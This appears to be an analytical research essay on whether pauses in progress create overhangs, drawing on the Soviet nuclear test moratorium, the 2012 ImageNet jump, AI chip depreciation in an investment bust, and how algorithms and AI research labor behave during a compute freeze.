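The Soviet Union carried out 138 nuclear tests in the 16 months after it resumed testing, about three times its 1958 rate. That was slightly more than the 1958 rate would have produced over the four years from 1959 to 1962. But the number of Soviet tests had been roughly doubling every year before the moratorium, and the total remained far below what that trend would have produced.

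More tests do not necessarily mean better weapons. The most famous result of the 1961 series was a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three times as powerful as any before it. Wellerstein reports that Soviet scientists built it in four months, using a casing left over from a 1956 project and a design principle first tested in February 1958. They could build it so quickly because they had earlier work to draw on, but the main parts of that work predated the moratorium.

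The bomb's size exaggerates the technical advance. A straight line through the earlier American records, 10 megatons in 1952 and 15 in 1954, reaches about 44 megatons by October 1961, so the Soviet bomb was less than two years ahead of that line. Two points are very weak evidence of a trend, and politics also affected the earlier figures. The US Air Force wanted to test a 60-megaton bomb in 1958, but President Eisenhower limited that year's test series to a combined 15 megatons.

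Explosive power for a given weight is a better measure, because missiles can carry only light warheads. A US panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied this for the 1961 series, partly by analyzing radioactive debris, and its findings are in the Office of the Historian's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, January 16*, partly declassified, from 1962. Among the tests of roughly 1 to 5 megatons, three seemed to be trials of devices from 1958, and another was of a very similar device. At least two showed "modest but significant improvements", and three left markedly different debris, which suggests new designs. A good part of the series was therefore work left over from earlier.

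In a March 1962 address, Kennedy said that more than half of the Soviet tests had focused on new weapons and had brought "substantial gains" (The White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*). He was announcing new American tests and had a reason to stress those gains, but he also said that the series had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. The data from the series would support two or three years of further analysis and experiments. This fits a July 1961 forecast by a scientific panel under Wolfgang Panofsky, made shortly before testing resumed. The panel thought surprises in the power-to-weight ratio of strategic warheads were very unlikely (Office of the Historian, *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*).

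The moratorium only partly supports Heninger's explanations. The first test came two days after the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and no leftover restrictions slowed the Soviet program. Americans did worry about losing talent. In 1958 a US working group predicted that the weapons laboratories would deteriorate faster if their staff believed the suspension was permanent, and Kennedy said that the country could not keep its best scientists waiting for an experiment that might never happen. The United States needed almost eight months to begin new atmospheric tests, yet it carried out more tests in 1962 than in any year before the moratorium.

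It is hard to tell how much of the surge came from stored designs and how much from the arms race. The Berlin crisis helped end the moratorium and also gave both countries a reason to test more. US analysts counted 44 tests in the 1961 Soviet series and 66 in the next, according to the Office of the Historian's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee, February 27*. If the first series had mainly cleared a backlog, the second should have been smaller. Greater effort probably explains much of the difference, and it could also add to a surge in AI progress if rivalry between countries ended a pause.

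### Image recognition in 2012

A jump in AI itself depended on chips developed for another industry. The ImageNet contest asked programs to identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet got 16.4 percent of the images wrong, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) calls that year a turning point.

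Most of the necessary methods were decades old. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces the main training method for neural networks to 1963 and a network design suited to images to 1982. Ordinary processors handled the calculations badly, and specialized chips were too expensive to develop without a large market, which video games provided. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) notes that competition in the games market drove down the price of graphics chips, which could speed up the training of neural networks by a factor of 50 or more.

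AlexNet is not a precedent by Heninger's standard, because no war or law had halted image recognition. Programs based on other methods were still improving, while a shortage of suitable hardware held neural networks back. The case does show what can happen when an input improves for unrelated reasons and researchers then adopt it. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equaled three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on whether one measures the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The series included only two earlier contests, too few to show Heninger's pattern of a trend, a pause and a return.

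Later results make 2012 look more like the start of a faster trend than a single jump. The table combines the results in Russakovsky and colleagues' paper with the 2015 figure from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Lowest error rate | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
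| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |

AlexNet's improvement was far larger than the previous year's, but the winners of 2014 and 2015 made bigger proportional gains. If researchers had used up an overhang in one step, progress would have slowed again after one exceptional year.

Training compute also began to grow faster without an obvious jump. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) examined more than 100 notable systems and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, with no noticeable discontinuity at the transition. If the whole field had taken up a 50-fold gain from graphics chips at once, training compute would have jumped by more than nine years of growth at the old rate. At the new rate, a 50-fold increase took almost three years.

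A sharper break may have come in late 2015, when large companies began to train models such as AlphaGo, which played the board game Go. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that these models used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the existing trend implied, or a little over three years of growth at the six-month doubling rate. They think the companies' larger budgets made this possible. If so, developers with enough money skipped several years of gradual scaling, though scaling had not paused beforehand. But Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that the large models form a separate group, and the compute used in record-setting training runs grew equally fast before and after 2015.

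## Would an investment bust leave chips that speed up a recovery?

Around 2015, large companies seem to have skipped several years of gradual scaling because they could afford much bigger training runs. An investment bust would take away such budgets but leave the chips already bought. Those chips could speed up a recovery only if they stayed useful through the stall and someone could afford to run very large numbers of them together.

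According to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, AI shares fell again on December 4, 2026, taking the Nasdaq index to 24,187, and OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed near $50 billion for two months. But Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### How a bust would unfold

Companies that depend on outside money would suffer most in a bust. In Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?*, the business scholar Andy Wu includes among them the companies that build models and the "neoclouds", which borrow to buy chips and rent them out. OpenAI has promised several suppliers contracts worth $100 billion, and some of them have borrowed to build data centers on the strength of those promises. If OpenAI could not pay, those borrowers would struggle to repay their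 lenders. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, a large neocloud, reached a record in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

In a bust, buyers would stop ordering chips while factories were still finishing earlier orders. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a small version of this in late 2026. Some chips would also be on their way to data centers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were running. A bust at that moment could have stranded several million in warehouses and half-finished buildings.

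Spending would have to fall a long way before the world's stock of compute stopped growing. The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so buyers added about 13 million that year. If they spent the same sum in each of the next three years, and price-performance rose 1.4-fold a year, they would add about 19, 26 and 37 million. The stock would then be roughly 100 million, five times its size at the end of 2025.

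In a real collapse, labs would shrink or merge. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that they would lay off highly skilled staff, raise prices and turn to defence contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If either failed, the cloud companies would keep the chips while the researchers went elsewhere.

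A bust preserves installed chips, buildings and power connections, but the field loses the chips that factories would otherwise have made and many of the people who know how to use the hardware. It also loses practice at very large training runs, so a team that returned after three years would have to relearn some of the skills.

### How chips lose value

AI chips rarely wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from Delta, a research computing cluster whose operators replaced six of 1,056 Nvidia chips. The annual replacement rate was 0.36 percent for the older A100 model and 0.82 percent for the H100. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of errors on the same cluster, found that no chip failure had caused a system-wide outage. At the H100 rate, about 2.5 percent of chips would be lost during a three-year stall. That rate is uncertain because it comes from about two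 replacements in 146 days, on machines that were not yet in full service. Neither rate covers chips left switched off for years.

The higher failure rates people cite seem to come from misreading Meta's figures for training Llama 3. Faulty chips and memory stopped that run, which used 16,384 H100s, 220 times in 54 days, or about nine stoppages a year for every hundred chips. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions rather than permanent chip failures, and that most memory errors need only a restart.

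Electricity costs can end a chip's working life much sooner. *Depreciation* (2025), a blog essay, argues that a chip is obsolete once its work earns less than its power costs, and uses Bitcoin mining as a warning. One estimate is that mining machines took about four years to become too slow to earn any coins, but another is that they stopped covering their electricity bills after only 15 months.

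Old AI chips were still far from that point in 2026. Zeoli reports that a six-year-old A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 to keep running, including $0.05 for power. Its rent would have to fall by 60 to 75 percent before the owner had a reason to switch it off. H100 rents have fallen by even more, from over $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 to $1.70 on a one-year contract in October 2025, before a shortage pushed the contract price back up to $2.35. A severe bust could therefore idle the oldest chips. In a milder one, most chips would keep running at low rents, and a lab that wanted them for training would have to outbid their current users.

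Newer chips also make old ones less valuable. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, then after three years a buyer can get the same compute for 36 percent of the original price. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, calls this replacement value and distinguishes it from book value and resale price. A low replacement value does not by itself justify scrapping a chip. Because the owner has already paid for the old chip, the decision depends on how the cost of running it compares with the full cost of buying and running a new one.

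A rough calculation suggests that owners with access to new chips would do well to replace their A100s but keep their H100s. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimates that one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs about $55,000, including its share of the data center. Over five years at 70 percent use, that is $1.80 an hour, or $0.72 for each 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. An A100 performs less than a third of that many operations per second, so the running cost alone for the same amount of work is about $1.33 with A100s, compared with $0.40 with H100s. In a bust, few owners could afford new chips, and chip designers might improve them more slowly, so even the A100s might stay in use longer than this calculation suggests.

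### The dispute over useful lives

Investors disagree about how many years a chip should last in company accounts. A longer life spreads the purchase price over more years, which makes current profits look higher. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Rajgopal, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Most of the figures in this table come from *Depreciation*, Zeoli and Epoch AI.

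| Years | Whose figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices | Possible economic life of Meta's chips |
| 3 to 6 | Epoch AI | Typical lifespan |
| 5 to 6 | Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle and Meta | Life of servers in company accounts |
| 7 | Macquarie, according to rumor | Life of chips that secure a loan |
| 7 to 9 | Zeoli | Age at which cloud companies retired older chips |

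Much of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different things. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in 2023 would earn half its six-year income in the first two years. Such a chip could be a poor investment after three years and still train a model well. The longer figures are therefore more relevant to a recovery after a three-year stall, at least for chips that were fairly new when the bust began.

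The shorter figures matter more for how a bust starts and how cheaply chips are resold. *Depreciation* gives the example of a borrower who defaults a year after buying chips, when a better chip is due soon. A lender that assumes a five-year life would value the chips at 80 percent of their original price, but a buyer might offer only 20 percent. Lenders who had to sell at that price would probably stop lending for new data centers, while the buyer would get compute at a fifth of its original cost.

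### Why unused fibre kept its value

Many people hope that an AI bust would leave something as useful as the optical fibre that telecom companies laid in the 1990s. The companies believed that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. According to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko noticed at the time that it was only doubling. A network built for three years of tenfold growth would have had room for a thousandfold increase, which takes ten years if traffic doubles annually.

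Fibre could sit unused that long because much of its cost lay in trenches and ducts that last for decades, and companies could cheaply replace the cable inside them. Chips left unused for ten years would compete with new ones offering 29 times as much compute for the same money, if compute per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year. In *When it all comes crashing down*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Princeton technology policy researcher Mihir Kshirsagar argues that newcomers bought fibre at bargain prices after the dot-com crash and built businesses on it, but that three-year-old AI chips would not let newcomers challenge the large technology companies, which could afford the latest ones. Kshirsagar also says that AI work wears chips out quickly, but the replacement records from Delta suggest otherwise.

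AI data centers are more specialized than ordinary ones. This limits their other uses but would not hinder a recovery in AI, which would need exactly these buildings. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard, told Transformer that they are poor at general computing and often stand far from users, where land and power are cheap. A reader reasonably objected in a comment that distance matters little for chatbots. A signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT takes about ten times as long to start answering.

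Buildings and power connections are the closest match to the fibre ducts. Computing equipment makes up more than half the cost of a new data center, but a good part of the money goes into things that age much more slowly than chips. A lab that took over a powered building would avoid most of the construction time needed to start from scratch. However, some of the power could go to other users before the recovery. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that new power plants and long-distance lines could serve other customers if data centers closed, although much of the local equipment would be of little use.

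### What returning money would buy

Even flat funding would sharply slow the growth of training compute. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculates that this compute grows 3.55-fold a year. If spending stopped rising, only the 1.4-fold yearly growth from better price-performance would remain. The compute of leading systems might grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but at the lower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. A commenter expects more chip production and better designs to raise the lower rate to 1.56-fold a year, which is still much slower than 3.55-fold.

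This arithmetic describes a plateau in spending, and a bust is worse. Suppose that funding collapses for three years and then returns to its old level overnight. In the worked example, which rounds the old growth in compute to 3.5-fold a year, chips by then provide 2.7 times as much compute per dollar, but the old trend would have multiplied compute 43-fold. A lab's new system would therefore have about 6 percent of the compute that the trend implied. If the lab could also use its old system alongside the new one, it would have 3.7 times its original compute. Before the stall, chips and algorithms together raised effective compute 12.25-fold a year, so this gain equals about six months of progress at the old rate. If funding returned to only half its old level, the new system would have only about a third more compute than the original.

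Chip makers might also cut prices to win back customers. In the same discussion, Nesov estimates that removing the chip designer's entire profit could cut the cost of a training system by about 60 percent. The lab's old budget would then buy about seven times as much compute as before the bust. That figure is an upper limit, since no company would sell for long without a profit, and even then the lab would be far below the old trend.

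Part of the shortfall from the trend after a bust would probably have appeared anyway, as spending growth ran into its limits. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a leading system for 2026 would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, and that continued growth would push the price to about $770 billion by 2030. Nesov thinks companies could not pay this unless AI had by then become far more useful.

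### Gathering idle chips for one run

New purchases alone would not produce a jump in training compute. A buyer who gathered many idle chips for a single run might do better:

size of jump = (chips gathered × operations per chip during the run) / operations in the largest earlier run

By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold. If the stock has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI last measured, it is now roughly 50 million. This estimate assumes that a bust idles a tenth of that stock, or 5 million, and that one buyer gathers them all. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the 16-bit precision that Nesov uses, so in a 3.5-month run at 40 percent of full speed, each would perform about 3.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

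The size of the largest earlier run is harder to estimate, because labs no longer publish the figures. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and later runs have probably been bigger. Nesov estimates that the data center at Abilene, Texas, planned for OpenAI's use in 2026, could support a run of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The table uses both figures, and also includes two smaller stocks of chips, based on Epoch AI's figures for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and the planned size of Colossus 2.

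| Chips gathered (H100-equivalents) | Operations in 3.5 months | Jump over Grok 4's run | Jump over a full run at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (Colossus 1) | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.2-fold | None |
| 1.4 million (Colossus 2, as planned) | 5.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 10-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 5 million (a tenth of the estimated stock) | 1.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 37-fold | 4.6-fold |

A 37-fold jump in compute would nearly match the 43-fold growth of the old trend, but it would not replace the gains from better algorithms that the trend also included. At the old rate of 12.25-fold yearly growth in effective compute, a 37-fold jump would equal about 17 months of progress, and a 4.6-fold jump about seven. The smaller figure is the better estimate if labs made full use of their new data centers before the bust.

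A jump in the size of training runs would require a buyer to combine several bankrupt data centers, because the previous owner of any one site could already have used all of it for a single run. Combining sites is difficult because a training run needs very fast connections between its chips. Five million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet would also draw about 5.5 gigawatts, almost three times what that fleet drew. If each cost as much to run as an H100 does now, running them for 3.5 months would cost about $5 billion. Renting them for the same period at $2.35 an hour each would cost about $30 billion.

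A lab might get some of the chips for a larger training run from its own fleet. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for a run about 13 times as large as Grok 4's. But about half of its compute served customers, and much of the rest went to experiments. If a bust drove customers away, a lab could move chips from inference to training without buying more, provided it could still pay the rent on them. The lab would give up revenue it might badly need.

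### Who could gather them

The companies best placed to gather idle chips already own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google had bought about 5 million H100-equivalents, as many as in the largest example. In a Harvard Gazette interview, Wu suggests that most of these companies would survive because they have plenty of customers outside AI. But Wu also thinks that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta don't see AI models as a major business in themselves. If so, they might rent out their spare chips or leave them idle instead of committing them to one enormous training run.

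Transformer suggests that companies or investors who expect human-level AI within ten years could use a crash to buy compute for "cents on the dollar". Anthropic has already made a large deal for a competitor's chips. In 2026, it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. But that was during a boom, when Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast. In a bust, a lab would need its own cash or a backer who wasn't worried about falling share prices.

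Governments could be such backers. The Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and Chatham House expects AI companies to pursue more of this work if consumer markets disappoint. A government that wanted a very large model could rent idle chips cheaply and hire a lab's remaining staff. It would have to do so before the staff dispersed, because it could not quickly rebuild an experienced team, even with defence money.

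Chatham House considers China less exposed to a bust because its AI companies draw on state funds and concentrate on cheaper, practical systems. That would help China keep working through the stall, but buying up American chips would be harder because the United States might respond to a bust with new export controls. China's own data centers are also much smaller than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A bust confined to the West would therefore be more likely to narrow the gap between the countries than to give China a sudden lead.

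For everyone else, investment would probably recover slowly. Investors became choosier after the dot-com crash, and lenders who had just sold chips at a heavy loss would want evidence that the next ones would pay. The sums involved would make them even more cautious. Nesov estimates that the cost of a leading system was growing 2.35-fold a year. If such a system cost $25 billion before a three-year stall, a system on the old trend would cost about $320 billion when the stall ended. Catching up with the trend over the following two years would mean paying about $1.8 trillion for a single system. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

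## Do unused algorithms build up when compute stops growing?

In a compute freeze, money and research talent are plentiful, but nobody can add to the world's stock of chips. This is nearly the reverse of an investment bust, which leaves AI with chips that few people can afford to use. A war or an earthquake might stop production at the few factories that make advanced chips, or power companies might be unable to supply new data centers. The installed chips keep running, and researchers keep looking for better methods.

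Most of the research done during a three-year stall would take effect along the way, rather than all at once when compute grows again. If a researcher finds a way to halve the cost of training at today's scale, the lab uses it in the next run, so capability rises straight away and none of the gain is left for later. A method can become part of an overhang only if it needs more compute than anyone has, either to work at all or to deliver its full benefit.

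### Methods that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced a small Transformer's modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

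The gains were larger in larger runs because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the size of a typical notable run in 2023 and estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The first two help more as runs grow, and together they make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

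The rule is a good example of what might go unnoticed during a freeze. Developers following a popular 2020 recipe spent most of any extra compute on larger models and little on more data. Researchers showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow equally. The mistake came partly from experimenting on small models, and it did little harm until training runs became much larger.

These estimates are rough. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 2023 figure extrapolates from them by a factor of more than 10,000. Changing the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's slopes by 25 percent in either direction gives a total gain between 485-fold and about 36,000-fold. The share of the gain that depends on scale is more robust, staying above half in both cases.

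Other experiments support this. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues trained small language models at two sizes. Methods they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Methods they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one. A lab that tested such a method only in small runs would probably discard it.

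In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Tillman (2026) thinks Gundlach and colleagues may understate the effect. They treat mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain, but other studies have found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with scale. Tillman also suspects that reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress, works better in large models, but says nobody has measured this cleanly.

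Better data may behave differently. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of data and model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. But careful selection of data may matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too. Tillman cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data. Some of what researchers learned during a freeze could therefore become less useful when compute grew again.

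### How large the hidden gain could be

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted allow a rough estimate of what a freeze could store. Part of a model's prediction error is unavoidable. In their experiments the rest falls with compute raised to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's lead therefore grows as

lead ∝ C<sup>1 − 0.067/0.093</sup> ≈ C<sup>0.28</sup>

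where C is the compute that the LSTM uses. With every tenfold increase in compute, the lead grows about 1.9-fold.

Suppose researchers discover something as important as the Transformer during a three-year freeze. They use it immediately at the frozen scale, so that part of the gain doesn't build up. If compute later grows 43-fold, to where the old trend would have taken it, the discovery becomes worth 2.9 times as much as during the freeze (43<sup>0.28</sup>). At the worked example's old rate, this hidden gain equals about five months of progress. If the discovery depended on scale as strongly as the 2022 correction, the hidden gain would be about sixfold, or nearly nine months of progress.

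Those gains are useful, but they are far smaller than three years of progress, and the field rarely makes a discovery as important as the Transformer. Several such discoveries together would produce a larger gain, as would a method that fails completely below some threshold and works very well above it. However, the methods in these studies improve gradually.

A freeze in the total stock of compute also leaves labs more freedom than a cap on the size of training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that 10 percent of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A lab in that position could make one run ten times as large if it stopped everything else. It could also train for longer, since waiting would no longer bring better chips. A lab could therefore test a method that needs only ten times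 the compute of today's largest run without waiting for the freeze to end, if it believed in the method strongly enough to commit the compute.

Noticing these algorithms is the harder problem. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as to use. Tillman adds that these discoveries become easier as compute grows, since even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin at the scale of 2026. So some of the catch-up after a freeze might come from ideas that nobody had during it.

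### What research finds on a fixed stock of chips

Whitfill and colleagues, whose estimate supplies the worked example's 3.5-fold rate for algorithms, have a model of how fast algorithms improve. It treats experiments as the main constraint on research:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute that goes into experiments. The number β describes how much harder ideas get to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes how strongly research responds to extra experiments. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that

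growth rate of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

In the worked example, compute and algorithms both grow 3.5-fold a year, so λ/β is 1. Whitfill and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI.

In a freeze E stops growing. If A starts at 1 and g is its old continuous growth rate, about 1.25 a year, then after t years

A = (1 + βgt)<sup>1/β</sup>

The model does not determine β itself, only its ratio to λ. The table shows what different values imply for a three-year freeze.

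| How much harder ideas get | Gain in algorithms over three years | Months of old progress |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (β = 0, the old pace continues) | 43-fold | 18 |
| β = 0.5 | 8.3-fold | 10 |
| β = 1 | 4.8-fold | 7.5 |
| β = 2 | 2.9-fold | 5 |

When β is 1, efficiency rises by the same amount every year instead of by the same factor. Algorithms become 2.25 times as efficient in the first year, but only 1.36 times in the third. The frontier advances more and more slowly throughout the freeze and ends up about 28 months behind the old trend.

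The evidence covers only half of the model, the effect of training compute when algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues studied two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. The study compared compute with each model's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that it can complete half the time. On logarithmic scales the points lie close to straight lines, and a single slope for all 30 points explains 91 percent of the variation within each group. Correcting for models that used more or less data than ideal raises this to 95 percent.

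The result supports the assumption that each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same factor. But it doesn't test the assumption that matters in a freeze, which is that algorithms need growing compute to improve. That assumption is hard to test with historical data because compute has grown at a steady rate throughout the period for which there are good measurements. Whitfill and colleagues also acknowledge that their model rules out a "software-only" take-off, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster on the same chips. Labor is not an input in the model, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have no effect on its results.

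Historical comparisons at a fixed scale give a partial check. Tillman calculates from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures that efficiency in runs of 10<sup>18</sup> operations doubled every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, or about sevenfold in three years. Patel and Han measured a 1.57-fold yearly gain from data and recipes combined, or about fourfold in three years. Both three-year gains are much closer to the 4.8-fold gain than to 43-fold.

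They are not a perfect comparison. The researchers who made those discoveries had growing amounts of compute, so they may have found more than they would have in a freeze. On the other hand, both figures leave out reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years. A gain of five- to tenfold seems a reasonable guess for human researchers, but it might be far too low if AI does the research.

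### Whether AI researchers could replace chips

Anyone who expects AI to take over AI research has good reason to doubt these low figures. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a single leading company already has enough compute to run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs. Leading companies employ thousands. In a freeze, such a workforce could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and use each chip more efficiently.

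Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examines how far that could go. The analysis uses a standard formula from economics called a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K is compute, L is the amount of research labor and α is a weight, which Davidson sets to one half. The number ρ describes how easily labor can replace compute. If ρ is below zero, each input limits what the other can achieve. For example, if K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L<sup>ρ</sup> approaches zero and Y approaches α<sup>1/ρ</sup>. For ρ = −0.2, that limit is 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32, so even an infinite number of perfect researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold.

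| | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Labor × 1,000 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| ρ = −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| ρ = 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

The entries are multiples of the speed before the extra labor was added. Epoch AI had argued for roughly the top row, using an estimate of ρ from American manufacturing. Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

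The economic estimates come from industries in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas adding large numbers of AI researchers would change it by factors of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms find new ways to use whatever is abundant, which moves ρ towards zero, and fast-thinking AI systems might make such changes to research in weeks. Davidson also finds the implied limits hard to believe, because at ρ = −0.4 even trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold.

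Davidson also argues that researchers need compute mainly to run experiments, and that better algorithms would let them run more experiments even during a freeze. If a lab can train a model of a given capability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that kind with the same chips. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Davidson replies that these became scarcer over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's total compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

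The findings on scale weaken that reply. If much of the measured progress came from the Transformer's advantage increasing as training runs grew, the steady trend does not show that researchers made discoveries at a steady rate. Experiments that use less compute also help less with scale-dependent methods, which may need many operations and not just a capable model. Davidson's case is more convincing for the many small improvements that work at any size.

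Attempts to measure ρ directly have been inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to wages. If compute and labor are easy to substitute, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the simplest analysis gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 means that labor can replace compute without limit. But when Whitfill and Wu accounted for larger models needing larger experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is effectively zero and would mean that extra labor is useless without extra compute.

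Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and weak data on research compute, which they assumed was always one third of training compute. The estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 suggests that research compute was nine times training compute. A constant error in this ratio would not matter, but the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

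Combining Davidson's formula with the earlier model gives a rough estimate of how far AI labor could make up for a freeze in compute. Suppose that ideas get harder at the rate β = 1, that ρ is −0.2, and that AI multiplies research labor a thousandfold from the first day of the freeze. Research is then ten times as fast, and algorithms improve about 40-fold in three years, which is almost exactly their old pace. With unlimited labor, research would be 32 times as fast and algorithms would improve about 120-fold. That equals 23 months of the old progress from chips and algorithms combined, so under these assumptions even unlimited labor would not make up for the missing chips over the 36 months. Labor could do much more if ρ is zero or ideas get harder more slowly. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year, in which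 case a freeze in compute would not be a stall.

Current systems do not seem to be near the point where progress could keep accelerating on fixed inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this could happen if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Its rough figure for the period since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, and rising. AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If total compute stopped growing, any further increase for these assistants would leave less compute for other uses.

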